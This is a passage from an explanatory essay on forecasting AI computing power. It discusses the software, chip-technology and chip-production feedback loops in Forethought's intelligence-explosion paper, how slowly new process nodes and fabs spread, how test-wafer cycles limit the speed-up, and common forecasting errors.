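All these estimates assume that people will keep designing chips and building fabs at roughly the present pace. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill consider what happens if AI systems take over this work. They describe three feedback loops in which better AI improves something that leads to still better AI.

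| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop could accelerate by itself | Possible growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and the use of trained models | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Chip designs, processes and manufacturing tools | Many months to change fabs and make new chips | About 65% | About a million-fold |
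| Chip production | The number of fabs and chips | Years to build fabs | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The growth figures are for effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. The authors call their numbers very rough.

The two hardware loops affect different parts of the growth identity. Better chip technology raises performance per wafer through the design cycle, while more chip production raises the number of wafers through the plant. Software improvements need no new chips, so a forecast of AI capabilities cannot consider only hardware.

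A loop accelerates if doubling the work put into it more than doubles the result, because each improvement then arrives sooner than the last. The paper estimates that each doubling of all hardware research inputs has produced about five doublings of computing speed per dollar. Bloom and colleagues' figures give a similar ratio for chip density. The number of researchers grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 4.2 doublings. Density doubled about every two years over that period, or about 21 times, which is about five doublings for each doubling of researchers.

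These ratios may overstate what AI could achieve by thinking alone, because past research inputs included test wafers, laboratories and machines as well as people's ideas. The authors accept that the ratio would be lower for mental work alone, but expect it to stay above one. Even then, progress could accelerate without being fast at the start. In one of their scenarios, AI automates all three loops, but delays hold progress to about its 2020–2024 pace at first.

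#### Process improvements also wait for plants

Davidson and colleagues separate chip technology from chip production partly because new technology reaches the market sooner than new fabs do. This is true of a new chip design that an existing fab can make, but less true of a new process node, which needs new tools and often a new fab before customers can buy chips made with it.

SEMI's forecast shows how slowly a node spreads. SEMI expects capacity at 2 nanometres and below to rise from under 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028. That would be about 36% of all advanced capacity, three years after TSMC began producing N2 in volume. If a new node raised performance per wafer by 35% and spread to 36% of wafers, the average would rise by only about 13%. AI customers could beat that average by buying the newest wafers first.

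The authors recognise the problem in an appendix, where they note that fabs can often start making a new chip design without delay, whereas ASML's improved EUV scanners must first be built and installed. They give two reasons why the slowest steps need not set the pace. One is that AI will automate the quick steps first, and the resulting progress will help shorten the slow ones. The other is that the slow steps often contribute only a small part of the progress.

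The reply about small contributions works well for basic materials science, which the authors consider a minor driver, but not for lithography, because they name ASML's research as one of the larger drivers of chip technology. If that research is important and takes years to reach fabs, the loop can run quickly only while chip designers keep finding improvements that existing fabs can produce. The authors estimate that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm, but they don't divide this between design and manufacturing.

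The other reply depends on whether AI can shorten the slow steps themselves.

#### Why trial runs limit the speed-up

Engineers developing a process need to test it on real wafers. A computer can suggest a thousand new settings in a minute, but a full wafer usually takes about 120 days to pass through a fab. If a new process needs ten successive rounds of full test wafers, with 30 days of analysis after each, those rounds would take about 1,500 days, or roughly four years.

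| What changes | Rounds | Days per round | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 150 | 1,500 |
| AI makes the analysis instant | 10 | 120 | 1,200 |
| AI also halves the number of rounds | 5 | 120 | 600 |
| The fab also finishes wafers in 50 days | 5 | 50 | 250 |

Instant analysis saves only a fifth of the time. Choosing better experiments or moving wafers through the fab faster saves much more. The 50 days in the last row are Rapidus's target. The example exaggerates the wait, because engineers already save time by running rounds in parallel and by testing a few steps without making a complete chip. But it still shows why faster thinking doesn't speed up development by the same proportion.

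Simulation could remove more of the rounds, but engineers have to check a simulation against real wafers before they can trust it for new materials or transistor shapes. Davidson and colleagues expect chip research to be automated later than software because AI developers will find it hard to collect training data. Much of the knowledge in the field passes directly from experienced researchers to newcomers.

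Physical delays can change, however. The authors point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, so nature can quickly reproduce computing devices as complex as a fly's brain. They concede that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, so the comparison does not prove that machines could make general-purpose chips that fast. The argument concerns what physics allows and does not predict when robots could build a fab in weeks.

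The delays in today's fabs are a better guide for forecasts over the next few years. AI is likely to improve chip designs and software first. It could then raise the output of existing fabs by finding causes of defects and scheduling wafers better. Building new fabs would speed up last, unless robots were already doing much of the construction.

### Two ways to get the forecast wrong

A forecaster who treats AI hardware as wholly granular assumes that output can keep growing by adding units, as it has since 2024, while one who treats it as wholly lumpy assumes that output grows only when new fabs add wafers. The table compares both with the earlier example, in which the AI share starts at 40% and stops rising at 90%, with this year's output of computing power set to 1.

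| Years from now | Wholly granular: 2.5-fold a year | Wholly lumpy: wafers only | All four factors, with a limit on the AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 1.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 1.7 | 17.4 |

The granular forecast is right for the first two years but more than twice the correct figure after four. The lumpy forecast is too low throughout, because it leaves out better designs and the shift of existing wafers to AI. It would also have missed the sixfold rise in 2023.

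Each approach can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose a shortage of fab capacity keeps the number of accelerators made each year constant, and companies have already made two years' worth. A forecaster who applies Wright's law to the number of chips, with a 20% learning rate, would expect costs to fall by 12% in the first year, 9% in the second and 7% in the third. That could be far too pessimistic about price-performance, because designers can release faster accelerators every year even if companies make no more chips than before.

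A forecast that adds capacity one fab at a time is too optimistic if it counts a new fab's full capacity from the day it opens. If output rises steadily over two years, the fab produces a quarter of its full annual output in the first year and three quarters in the second. Some of those wafers will go into phones and other products, and the rest will add few accelerators while packaging or memory capacity is short.
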